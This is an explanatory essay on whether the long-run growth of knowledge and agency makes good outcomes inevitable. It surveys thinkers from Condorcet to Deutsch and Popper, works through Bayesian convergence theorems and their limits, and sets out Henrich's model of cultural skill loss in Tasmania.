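# Does the long-run growth of knowledge and agency make good outcomes inevitable?

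## The argument, its history and what "inevitable in the limit" means

The idea of progress is the belief that the human condition has improved over history and will go on improving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress*, it first appeared as a doctrine in eighteenth-century Europe and flourished in the nineteenth. Most theorists backed away from it in the twentieth, after the world wars, the Holocaust and the use of nuclear weapons. Some thinkers have held a stronger version, arguing that people who reason and learn also catch their own mistakes, so given enough time their understanding becomes accurate, their power to act on it grows, and things turn out well. The strictest form, the inevitability claim, is that given unlimited time, the growth of knowledge and agency brings good outcomes with probability one.

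Knowledge here means true beliefs with good grounds and the know-how that rests on them, whether held in people's heads or stored in books and machines. Agency is the capacity of a person, group or civilization to achieve its aims. A good outcome is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom, happiness and the realization of human capabilities as the main candidates for a single measure of well-being, and adds that anyone who prefers several measures must show that they support each other or at least do not conflict. The argument can be examined under any of these standards, but defining a good outcome as whatever the most capable agents want would make it true by definition that growing agency produces good outcomes.

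### The six steps

Spelled out, the argument is a chain, and it goes through only if all of the following hold.

1. Beliefs converge. A learner who keeps gathering evidence ends up believing the truth, a thought that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce put in its classic form.
2. Knowledge is kept. Later generations still have what earlier ones learned, or can recover it.
3. Groups pool it well. The partial knowledge of many people adds up to accurate shared beliefs, free of systematic error (error that leans one way, so that more people or more evidence do not average it out).
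4. Civilization survives uncorrupted. It lasts long enough for learning to take effect and makes no irreversible mistake on the way.
5. Aims improve. People who understand the world better come to want better things.
6. Outcomes follow. Many agents with accurate beliefs and good aims produce a good result when they act together.

An argument like this is usually less likely to hold than its least likely step. If someone gives each of the six steps a 90% probability, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9^6, or about 53%. To be 90% confident in the whole argument, one would need to be a little over 98% confident in each step.

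Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. If the same circumstances cause all the steps to fail together, the joint probability could be as high as 0.9, and if no two failures ever coincide, it drops to 0.4. The 0.53 figure is the probability that this argument for a good outcome succeeds, not the probability of a good outcome, which could also come about by luck or some other route. The inevitability claim is much more demanding, since it requires every step to hold with probability one.

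Beliefs may take any number of centuries to converge, and a civilization with powerful weapons and poor aims may not last that long.

### Limits, certainty and staying put

A statement about the limit describes where a process tends as time goes on without end, and gives no date. The marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, wrote the best-known defence of progress. In its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he predicted that the average length of human life would rise for ever. He distinguished two ways this could happen. A quantity can keep rising towards a ceiling that it never passes, as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 approaches 1, or it can eventually rise above any given number. Both look like "indefinite" improvement to somebody who does not know whether there is a ceiling, and Condorcet admitted that people were in this position about human perfectibility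 in general. A society could therefore improve in every century for ever and still never become good, if the ceiling on its improvement is below the standard for a good society.

An event with probability one is certain except in a set of cases whose total probability is zero. If someone tosses a fair coin for ever, heads will turn up at some point with probability one, because the chance of an unbroken run of tails halves with every toss. An endless run of tails is logically possible but has probability zero.

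In the theory of learning, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing the evidence. Updating means revising those probabilities as evidence arrives, favouring each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly it predicted what happened. If someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or loaded to land heads three times in four, they should raise the probability that it is loaded to 0.6 after one head and to about 0.69 after two.

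Lastly, an absorbing state is a condition that cannot be left once entered, such as extinction.

This vocabulary helps separate four claims that writers on progress tend to conflate. The first, bare possibility, is that no law of nature rules out a good outcome. The second is that a good outcome has a positive probability, however small. The third, certain arrival, is the much stronger claim that a good outcome will happen at some time with probability one. The fourth and strongest, certain permanence, is that it will happen and then last. Most people who hear that things will turn out well in the end probably take this to mean permanence.

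A simple model shows that a society can be certain to reach a good condition without staying in it. In the model, a society is in either a good or a bad condition each century. From the bad condition it moves to the good one with probability 0.1, and from the good condition it slips back with probability 0.3. Over endless time, with probability one, the society reaches the good condition infinitely often but slips back every time. The chance that it stays in the good condition for n more centuries is 0.7 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows, and in the long run it spends only a quarter of its centuries there.

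If there is also a 1 in 100 chance of extinction every century, whatever the society's condition, a society that starts out badly has a 10 in 11 chance of ever reaching the good condition (0.1 divided by 0.11). More time does not raise that chance, and extinction becomes certain in the limit.

A model like this can also produce permanence, but it needs a special assumption. Suppose extinction is again impossible, and each unbroken century in good condition halves the risk of slipping back, from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075 and so on. Each good spell then has roughly a 51% chance of lasting forever. Because a society that falls back always gets another try, one of these spells will eventually last, with probability one. Anyone who defends the full inevitability claim has to show that the real world resembles this version of the model, in which no ruin is final and the risk of relapse shrinks fast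 enough.

### From Condorcet to Comte

Condorcet wrote *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*, now usually called the *Sketch*, while hiding from an arrest warrant. It was published in 1795, the year after he died in a prison cell. In it he set out to show that human perfectibility has no limit except the duration of the globe, and that progress may speed up or slow down but can never go backwards. He made this conditional on the earth keeping its place in the universe and suffering no upheaval that would take away people's present faculties and resources.

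Condorcet addressed nearly every step of the argument. Some people feared that knowledge would one day grow too large for any mind to hold. He replied that as facts multiply, people learn to group them under more general facts, so the same mind can take in more. A young man leaving school in his day, he said, might know more mathematics than Newton had. He thought alphabetical writing had secured progress for good by preserving knowledge. He expected universal education to stop clever people from deceiving the ignorant, and to enlarge the pool of talent, since he estimated that scarcely one gifted person in fifty received the education needed to develop a gift. He also expected good laws to align each individual's interest with the common interest.

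Condorcet's case is weakest where he links knowledge to virtue. He wrote that nature has joined truth, happiness and virtue by an unbreakable chain, but much of the supporting passage consists of rhetorical questions. He asked, for example, whether a mistaken view of one's own interest is not the most frequent cause of harmful acts. It may be, but people can also judge their interests correctly and still do harm. This matters because Condorcet relied on moral progress elsewhere. When he asked whether population might some day outgrow the means of feeding it, he answered that by then people would recognise a duty to give future beings happiness and not merely existence. That answer works only if moral progress keeps pace with progress in agriculture.

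Condorcet's *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind* has a chapter on the loss of learning in medieval Europe, after which, he wrote, the light of reason returned to the West, "never again to be extinguished". He expected this recovery to last because communication was now spreading across the globe, whereas the Greeks' progress had been lost to other nations for lack of communication between peoples. This is a fair argument that another such loss was less likely, but it falls well short of showing that one could never happen.

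Eleven years earlier, Immanuel Kant had published a very different account, *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He began from the premise that nature gives no creature a capacity in vain. He argued that one lifetime is too short to develop human reason fully, so the species must do it over many generations. He thought this progress could begin without anyone intending it, through what he called "unsocial sociability". People need company but cannot bear to give way to one another, and the resulting rivalry develops their talents, much as trees in a forest grow tall and straight because they compete for light. States compete in the same way, until war, debt and exhaustion push them into a league of nations.

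Kant also considered what would follow if nature had no such plan. States might collide at random, like particles of matter, until by luck they formed an arrangement able to maintain itself. That arrangement would be a good absorbing state, and luck might eventually produce it if the collisions were endless and no other absorbing state stood in the way. Kant thought such an accident could hardly occur. He also considered the possibility that human discord would end by annihilating civilization. He ruled out both outcomes only by supposing that nature as a whole has a purpose, so readers who reject that supposition are left with the two alternatives he wanted to avoid. He stated his conclusion cautiously, writing of hope and a consoling view of the future, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he denied anyone could infer the path of history with certainty from the facts.

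G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on the subject in Berlin in the 1820s, had fewer reservations. In *Hegel's Philosophy of History* (1953 translation), he described world history as the progress of the consciousness of freedom. In his account, the ancient East knew that one person is free, the Greeks and Romans that some are, and Christian Europe that all are. He thought individuals bring this progress about while pursuing their own ambitions. Just as a builder uses fire, wind and water to make a house that then keeps them out, human passions build up a structure of law that restrains those passions. Hegel called this the cunning of Reason and held the process to be necessary.

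Hegel compared history to a slaughter-bench and called its periods of happiness blank pages. Someone who measures outcomes by happiness could therefore accept his whole story and still deny that it ends well. If every disaster can count as a means to the final purpose, it is also hard to see what event could count as evidence against the story. The German philosopher Theodor Adorno, writing in exile during and after the Second World War, raised a similar objection to any view of history that would make the murder of millions of Jews an interlude.

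Auguste Comte, the French thinker who coined the word "sociology", attributed progress to changes in how people explain things. In his *Positive Philosophy* (1832), he argued that every branch of knowledge passes through three stages. People first explain events by the actions of gods, then by abstract essences, and finally, in the positive stage, by laws that connect one observable event with another. Astronomy reached the positive stage first because it was the simplest and most general science. Physics, chemistry and physiology followed, but the study of society had yet to get there. Once it did, Comte wrote, positive knowledge would keep growing but could "never again change its character". This is close to the modern idea of an absorbing state, one that a process never leaves once it enters, with the scientific outlook as that state. Comte based this claim about all future centuries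 on about two centuries of history, in which the sciences had moved steadily in one direction since Bacon, Descartes and Galileo.

John Stuart Mill admired Comte's account of the past but did not share his view of the future. Mill thought continued improvement was possible but not inevitable, and he expected it to stop in Europe if institutions silenced their most creative members.

### Smart, Deutsch and Popper's objection

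The strong version still has defenders, including John Smart, an American futurist who studies complex systems. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he says he believes that human and technological networks "grow increasingly good, the longer we survive", as a function of their complexity. He compares this to biological development, in which an embryo is fragile and a child unpredictable, but an adult is stable and regulates itself. He expects civilizations to mature similarly, held together by growing ethics and empathy. As evidence, he cites the long decline of violence described by Steven Pinker and others, but he concedes that little science currently exists to prove or disprove the idea.

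Some people have acted on this belief anyway. From 1999, the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars without asking permission, because he thought any beings able to receive them would be morally better than humans. If he was wrong, such a message could do great harm.

Smart's case has two weaknesses. First, when he writes "the longer we survive", he assumes survival, so even if he is right, he is right only about civilizations that last. One reader of the essay raised the related problem of survivorship bias. Embryos with serious defects die early, so adults look robust partly because only the survivors are left to observe. Smart answered that maturing organisms also acquire regulatory systems that steady them, and that his intuition is that this is the larger factor. Counting could settle the question for embryos, but we have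 a sample of only one technological civilization. Second, the analogy itself is weak because development in living things continues through old age to death. Smart accepts this, and even remarks that elderly organisms become too stable and therefore brittle. He regards the network of life as a whole as immortal, but that would not ensure the survival of any particular civilization within it.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a weaker and more careful view, which he calls the principle of optimism, that all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge. He divides all conceivable physical transformations into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that people could achieve with the right knowledge. In a passage quoted by Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, he argues that there is no third kind. If a transformation remained out of reach whatever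 anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and so itself a law. It follows that problems are soluble, in the sense that the right knowledge would solve them. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him whether an end to war is possible, and Deutsch said yes for this reason.

This shows only that good outcomes are possible, and Deutsch does not claim more. In *The Principle of Optimism*, from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls optimism in the first instance "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". When people fail, he writes, it is because they did not know enough in time. The timing matters because a cure discovered after the patient has died was also achievable given the right knowledge. In an extract printed by New York Moves, he adds that saving civilization may be difficult without being improbable,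 just as a hard mathematical problem is not unlikely to be solved merely because it is hard. That is true, but it does not show that success is likely. It is also doubtful that all evils come from ignorance, since some people do harm knowingly. Deutsch's principle survives this objection only if moral failings also count as a lack of knowledge. The philosopher John Danaher defends a similarly modest optimism about technology, in which success depends on what people collectively do.

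Deutsch takes much of this from Karl Popper, the Austrian-British philosopher of science, who believed in a duty to be optimistic and was also the best-known critic of laws of historical progress. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper offered what he considered a logical refutation of such laws, and the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces its outline. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The second premise is the most important, and the reasoning behind it is that anyone who predicted a discovery in full detail would already have made it.

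Popper's argument counts against claims that a good outcome is certain to arrive or certain to last, at least when someone derives them from a law of historical development, as Comte did. It does not show that these claims are false, only that nobody can assert them as scientific predictions. It counts equally against deducing inevitable collapse from a supposed law of decline. It does not count against the weaker claims that a good outcome is possible or has some positive probability.

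A defender of inevitability can reasonably reply that claims about the limit often require no knowledge of the details. Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin, but everybody can say that heads will turn up eventually, and perhaps we can likewise foresee where learning leads without foreseeing what people will learn. But the coin's chances stay the same from toss to toss. In the model of the good and bad centuries, the probabilities of recovery and relapse are also fixed by assumption, while in actual history an invention such as printing or the nuclear bomb can change both, in directions nobody could have worked out beforehand. The defender therefore can't answer Popper's objection just by extending past trends, and needs an argument from some general feature of learning that would hold no matter what there is to discover.

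## How one learner's beliefs converge on the truth, and when they do not

Peirce thought inquiry converges on the truth because it corrects its own mistakes. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he described investigators who measure the speed of light by unrelated methods, using the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's satellites or electrical measurements. Their results may differ at first, but they move steadily towards one value as each investigator improves their method. Peirce believed all scientific research works like this, and he took truth to mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

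If truth were whatever inquiry ends up with, beliefs would converge on it by definition, and the first step of the argument would be trivial. The philosopher Hanti Lin raises this worry in *Convergence to the Truth* and answers that Peirce's writings give strong evidence that he held a realist view, on which truth does not consist in agreement. On that view, the claim that inquiry converges on the truth is a substantial claim about method.

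### Peirce's self-correcting method

The method is induction, which Peirce understood as judging a whole collection from a sample. If a sample gives the wrong proportion, more sampling brings the estimate closer to the true one. He supported this with the law of large numbers, the theorem that a sample's average approaches the true average of its source as the sample grows. Liszka (2019) recounts in *Peirce's convergence theory of truth redux* that Peirce declared in a 1902 grant application that induction cannot end in a false conclusion if people persist in it indefinitely. He thought this would hold even if the universe were ruled by a malign power determined to mislead them.

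That claim is too strong, because the law of large numbers covers only fair samples from something with a stable proportion. A malign power could show us one white ball, then two black, four white, eight black, and keep doubling the run. The share of black balls would keep swinging between about one third and two thirds, however many we sampled. Peirce came close to conceding this in 1900, when he discussed repeated measurements of the distance to a fire. He allowed that results which cluster more tightly over a million trials might start to spread out after a billion, and that we can only hope they approach a single value.

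Peirce used the word "hope" more over the years. According to Liszka, his 1878 essay described the followers of science as "fully persuaded" that investigation would give one certain solution to each question, and in 1893 he changed this to a "cheerful hope". That same year he told a critic that inquirers may hope for agreement on the particular questions they are working on, but may assume no more than that. Legg (2014), in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*, quotes a 1908 letter in which Peirce declined to say that there must be a belief a person would reach by inquiring far enough. He said only that if there is such a belief, he calls it truth.

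Liszka disagrees with scholars who conclude from this that Peirce had only hope left. He argues that Peirce still held that inquiry would converge if people continued it properly, and that it already has on a great many questions. Peirce pointed to the undisputed facts that fill dictionaries, guidebooks and works of science. But Liszka also accepts that inquiry will probably not succeed on every question, and people may not continue it properly. In the 1878 essay Peirce allowed that human perversity might keep an arbitrary proposition universally accepted for as long as the species lasts, leaving some later species to find the truth. That possibility is compatible with his theory, but not with the claim that humans will inevitably converge on the truth.

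Legg points out that Peirce can hold that every question is eventually answered without holding that there will be a time when all questions have been answered. A civilization could therefore answer each question eventually and still be ignorant of something vital at every moment of its history.

### A worked example with a coin

When a learner updates probabilities by the Bayesian rule described earlier, we can calculate how fast its beliefs converge. Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, and the learner considers only two hypotheses: that the chance is 0.6 and that it is 0.5. A head is 1.2 times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the false one (0.6 divided by 0.5), so each head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.2, while each tail multiplies them by 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.5).

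Taking natural logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, with the result in units called nats. A head adds 0.182 nats in favour of the truth and a tail takes away 0.223. Since heads come up 60% of the time, the average gain per toss is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 nats.

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival from the truth. It is positive whenever the two hypotheses give different predictions, which is the basic reason evidence favours the truth in the long run. A learner who starts at 1000 to 1 against the truth has to gain ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats, to reach even odds. At 0.020 nats a toss, this takes about 340 tosses, and reaching 1000 to 1 in favour takes about 340 more.

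These are averages, and individual learners may be unlucky. After 340 tosses, about one learner in six will still hold odds of 40 to 1 or worse against the truth. About 2% will still favour the wrong hypothesis after 1000 tosses, and about one in 10,000 after 2000. The proportion shrinks towards zero but never reaches it in a finite number of tosses.

Initial stubbornness delays a learner fairly little. A learner who starts at a million to one against the truth needs only twice as many tosses as one who starts at a thousand to one. Similarity between the hypotheses causes a much longer delay. If the true chance of heads were 0.51 instead of 0.6, the learner who starts at 1000 to 1 would need about 34,500 tosses to reach even odds. Tosses are also quick, whereas some of the questions that matter most to a civilization, such as which institutions last, may yield one good observation in a generation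 or a century. At one per century, 340 observations would take 34,000 years.

Lin distinguishes two kinds of convergence. Under uniform convergence, an amount of evidence fixed in advance is enough for the learner to reach the truth, whatever the world is like. Under pointwise convergence, the learner reaches the truth in every possible world, but the amount of evidence needed varies between worlds and has no upper limit. Lin's example is the question whether all ravens are black. Someone who says "yes" until a non-black raven turns up will be right in the end, provided that any exception would eventually appear. But no number of black ravens guarantees that the next one will be black, so uniform convergence is impossible. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap complained that pointwise standards place no constraint on what anyone should believe now. Lin replies that we should require more wherever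 more is achievable, for instance that a learner who has found the truth never abandons it. In the raven problem, this requirement rules out ever concluding that some raven is non-black while every raven seen so far has been black, even at the start.

### Merging and bounded error

Real learners face far more than two hypotheses. The best-known general result is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) sets it out for a world that produces a 0 or a 1 in every period. Let Q be the true probabilities and P the learner's. The theorem requires that P give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q, or in mathematical terms, that Q be absolutely continuous with respect to P. If this condition holds, then with probability one the largest gap between the learner's forecasts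 and the true probabilities, over all events however distant, shrinks to zero. The theorem also implies that enough shared evidence will bring the opinions of two people who disagree together, if those opinions are compatible in this sense.

The condition can fail even for a learner who seems completely open-minded. Suppose a learner starts out thinking that a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This learner gives zero probability to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly 0.6, because 0.6 is one point among infinitely many. If the true chance is 0.6, that frequency is certain, so the condition fails, and the learner will keep giving it zero probability however many tosses they see. Their forecasts for the next toss will still converge on 0.6. Game theorists call this more modest success weak merging, and it is enough for most practical purposes.

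Neither kind of merging comes with a timetable. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, proved something stronger in 1978, a finite limit on a learner's total prediction error over all future time. The proof is short. Suppose the learner's forecasts are a weighted mixture of hypotheses in which the truth has weight w. The mixture then gives any run of data at least w times the probability that the truth gives it, so on average the learner can never fall more than ln(1/w) nats behind the truth. That shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, and each of these is at least twice the squared error of the forecast. It follows that

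expected total squared error ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

The coin learner who starts at 1000 to 1 against the truth can have a total expected squared error of at most about 3.45. The learner nearly reaches that limit, since predicting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6 adds 0.01 per toss for some 340 tosses.

Solomonoff applied this to a mixture of every hypothesis that a computer program could express, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length. If the shortest program for the true process is 1000 bits long, the total squared error is at most about 347. The learner can expect to be off by more than 0.1 on no more than about 35,000 occasions, over the entire future. The bound doesn't determine when those errors happen, and it counts harmless errors the same as fatal ones. It also assumes that data keep arriving whatever the learner does, which fails if learning requires dangerous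 action.

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, because no computer, however powerful, can calculate the mixture. For any forecasting method that a computer can run, someone can write a program that runs the method at each step and outputs whichever result the method gave the lower probability. The method will forecast that program's output badly forever, even though the output follows a simple rule. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in the 1960s. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) draws the general conclusion that a Bayesian learner cannot include every possible truth from the start, even in theory.

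Solomonoff's bound is an average over all the sequences that the true process might produce. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) instead study single sequences, using forecasters whose probabilities a computer can calculate. They characterize the random sequences, roughly those that pass every computable test for suspicious patterns, as the ones along which forecasters with suitably compatible starting points merge, with a finite total divergence. This makes "probability one" more concrete, because learning of this kind succeeds if the world's data are typical of the process behind them and may fail otherwise.

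### When the conditions do not hold

Each of these guarantees depends on the learner giving the truth some weight at the start, because updating multiplies probabilities and a probability of zero stays at zero. In *Objectivity and Bias*, the philosopher Gordon Belot gives the example of somebody who starts out certain that a coin is fair and stays certain through an endless run of heads. In *Permissivism, the Value of Rationality, and a Convergence-Theoretic Epistemology*, Ye compares two friends, one with a credence of 0.9 in some proposition and the other with a credence of 0. If your own credence is 0.3, you will expect the second friend to be more accurate today. But under suitable conditions the first friend will reach the truth whether the proposition is true or false, while the second never will if it is true.

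Few people assign any hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, but everyone leaves out hypotheses they have never thought of. A learner is misspecified when its set of hypotheses does not contain the truth. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, such a learner's probabilities come to concentrate on the false hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

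Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.6, but the learner considers only 0.5 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.020 nats per toss for 0.5 and 0.311 for 0.9, so the log odds in favour of 0.5 grow by about 0.29 nats per toss on average. Starting from even odds, the learner reaches 1000 to 1 in favour of 0.5 after about 24 tosses, whereas the earlier learner needed 340 to get from 1000 to 1 against the truth back to even odds. More evidence makes this learner more confident in something false, so high confidence doesn't show that the learner ever considered the truth.

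When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on either. This happens if a coin is fair but the learner considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as its probability of heads. The learner is more than 99.9% sure of 0.6 whenever heads lead by at least 18, and of 0.4 whenever tails lead by that much. With probability one, both happen infinitely often, so the learner keeps switching between near-certainty in 0.6 and near-certainty in 0.4.

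The natural remedy is to add new hypotheses as people think of them, as scientists do. But de Heide shows that this can destroy the guarantee of convergence, even if the true hypothesis is among those added. The danger comes from hypotheses made to fit data already seen. Suppose that after 100 tosses of our coin, someone proposes that the tosses were bound to come out exactly as they did. The true hypothesis typically gives that exact record a probability of about 1 in 10^29. Even if the learner gives the new proposal only a one in a billion chance at first, the learner will then judge it around 10^20 times more probable than the true hypothesis. A few more tosses will probably refute it, but someone can then propose another, and this can go on forever. De Heide's solution is to score a new hypothesis on old data no higher than the learner's own past forecasts. This restores a version of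 the guarantee from the time the true hypothesis joins the list, though the mathematics doesn't ensure that anyone will think of it.

For some questions, a learner has no relevant evidence. Belot imagines trying to work out from a record of heads and tails whether a fair coin is a penny or a quarter, which no number of tosses will reveal. Legg discusses a historical example, whether Winston Churchill sneezed more often than Franklin Roosevelt on a certain day in 1941. Peirce warned against giving up on such questions too soon. He liked to point out that Comte had named the chemical composition of the stars as something nobody could discover, shortly before the spectroscope made the discovery possible. Comte's mistake is a good reason not to declare a particular question hopeless, but it does not show that every past event has left a trace.

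A learner may also predict well without understanding causes. A falling barometer reliably comes before a storm, so someone who has only watched barometers could forecast storms well while believing that the barometer causes them. They would discover the mistake only if they tried to prevent a storm by interfering with the barometer. Merging theorems concern forecasts of what the learner will observe, and two theories that give the same forecasts can disagree completely about what would happen if someone intervened. Agency depends on knowing what one's actions will do, so this is a serious gap in the larger argument. Experiments can often fill it if someone carries them out.

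Peirce's account has a related difficulty even when only prediction matters. Legg reports that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine saw no reason why an eternity of sensory evidence should favour one scientific theory over all others. Raska similarly observes in *The Pragmatic Regulative Concept of Convergence and the End of History* that convergence, understood as agreement, presupposes an end point.

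### Belot's objection

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) treats the convergence theorems as a problem for Bayesianism ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). A Bayesian learner must assign zero probability to the set of data sequences on which its own learning would fail. Belot argues that this forces learners to be certain of success even on problems where failure is the normal outcome.

Belot's main example is a learner who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to say after each digit whether the two occur equally often in the long run. No method can always succeed, because an opponent who chooses the digits can alternate zeros and ones until the learner answers "yes", then show two ones for every zero until the answer changes to "no", then go back to alternating. Either the learner keeps switching and never settles on an answer, or it stops switching and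 the opponent continues the same pattern forever, which makes the learner's final answer wrong. Belot shows that the problem also arises when a scientist receives, one after another, the strengths of the waves that make up a smooth curve, and has to decide whether the number of waves is finite.

"Typical" has a technical meaning here, from topology. Suppose two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee it whatever the first one does. Call a learner open-minded if no finite amount of data could fix its answer for good. On each turn, the second player can add enough digits to make an open-minded learner answer "yes" and then enough to make it answer "no", so endless switching is typical. Yet if the learner is Bayesian, it is certain that its answer will eventually stop switching.

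For the inevitability claim, it matters whether the probability of one is the true chance of reaching the truth or only the learner's confidence of reaching it. If the truth is a chance process to which the learner gave some weight, the true chance can also be one. Otherwise, the learner can be certain of reaching the truth without having any real prospect of it.

Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that the topological standard is self-defeating, because meeting it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In the two-player game, the second player can always add enough ones to push the share of ones above 99%, and then enough zeros to push it below 1%. Sequences whose frequencies never settle are therefore typical in this sense, and ordinary coin-tossing, where frequencies do settle, counts as atypical. Kadane and colleagues prefer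 to measure modesty by whether people with rival opinions let new evidence resolve their disputes. This is a strong reply to the charge of arrogance, although Belot can point out that some Bayesian statisticians have long distrusted priors that fail on typical hypotheses.

*Pride and Probability* shows that convergence is typical, even in Belot's sense, for several classes of problem. But every sufficiently complex class contains problems like Belot's example, for which convergence is not typical.

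Other philosophers have tried to make Bayesian learners less certain of themselves. The theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Adam Elga showed that a learner who gives up this rule can doubt its own eventual success, and Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, also examine what happens without it. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the supposedly modest opinions in both proposals can converge to certainty in a falsehood, which seems a serious drawback.

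Pomatto and colleagues show that merging can hold or fail without the rule. Where it fails, two people can begin with compatible opinions, update them correctly by Bayes' theorem and still disagree forever. They also prove that some opinions keep the merging property while giving zero probability to every topologically small set. The sequences in which the frequency of ones settles form such a set, so anyone with one of these opinions would be certain in advance that the frequency never settles. Kadane and colleagues object to this kind of extreme view.

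Lin offers another way to judge a learner, by the highest standard anyone could meet on the problem at hand. On this view, nobody is at fault for failing where success is impossible. Belot agrees that such failure doesn't count against a method, but he objects to the confidence that goes with it.

In an earlier reply to Belot (2015), Simon Huttegger argued that most of the worry disappears if we read the theorems as claims about very large but finite numbers of observations. A learner can then reasonably expect to get close to the truth with high probability, as the coin learner does after 2000 tosses. This is probably the most sensible way to understand convergence, but it leaves a chance of error at every stage, so the theorems read this way do not show that a learner will be right with probability one by any particular date.

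## How knowledge is lost, and whether it comes back

Convergence theorems describe a learner who never forgets. A Bayesian learner's current probabilities reflect all the evidence it has seen. But a civilization loses knowledge when the people who have it die, unless younger people learn it or somebody can still read and use what they wrote down.

Even slight forgetting removes the guarantee. The earlier coin learner gains on average 0.020 nats of evidence for the truth per toss. If 1% of the accumulated evidence fades before each new toss, the average total levels off at about 2 nats, or odds of roughly 7 to 1, where losses equal gains. The total still varies by chance around that level, so the learner will favour the wrong hypothesis about 8% of the time, however long the tossing goes on.

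### A model of imperfect copying

The best-known model of how a society can lose skills without anyone becoming less intelligent is in the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He imagines N people, each with some level of skill at a task such as making fishing nets. In each generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person from the previous one. Most end up less skilled than that expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

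Henrich draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The peak lies α below the expert's skill, so α is large for skills that are hard to copy. The width of the curve is β, which is large when learners' attempts vary a lot.

Average skill changes for two reasons. Learners copy the best person and not an average one, and in a Gumbel distribution the best of N people exceeds the average by about β ln N. They then lose α − 0.577β on average in the copying (the 0.577 appears because the mean of the curve lies that many widths above its peak). Putting the gain and the loss together gives

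change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The change is zero at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is eight times β, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the expert, and the critical population is about 1,670. Average skill rises by 0.87β per generation with 4,000 learners and falls by 0.74β with 800. The critical population is about 230 for an easier skill, with an α/β ratio of 6, and about 4,550 for a harder one, with a ratio of 9. A population that shrinks from 4,000 to 800 can therefore lose its more difficult techniques while still improving the simple ones.

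The model also gives a reason lost skills might stay lost. A gifted person can reinvent a technique at any time, but with too few learners, the next generations copy it badly and it disappears again. Henrich points out that this could happen repeatedly without leaving archaeological traces.

### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from roughly the last 3,500 years. Stone tools became finer over the same period, as one would expect if they were easier to copy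 than bone tools. From an estimated population of 4,000, Henrich reckoned that the pool of learners for a typical skill was about 800 people.

The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs and that losing some skills did not harm them. He thought the skills more likely disappeared because people changed how they got their food. Henrich had already challenged explanations of this kind by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate and also hunted seals, but had bows, nets and barbed spears. The comparison makes it hard to attribute the difference to climate, but it doesn't show that the Tasmanians went short of anything.

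The model also requires that Tasmanian bands learned from one another, since otherwise the rising sea would not have changed how many people anyone could copy. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, his reply to Read, Henrich (2006) noted that hunting with dogs spread quickly across the whole island once it began.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, made a more damaging criticism. They maintain that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which surely takes more skill. If the population had become too small to keep making bone points, it should have lost these harder crafts as well. The two sides disagree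 about the canoes, however. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam.

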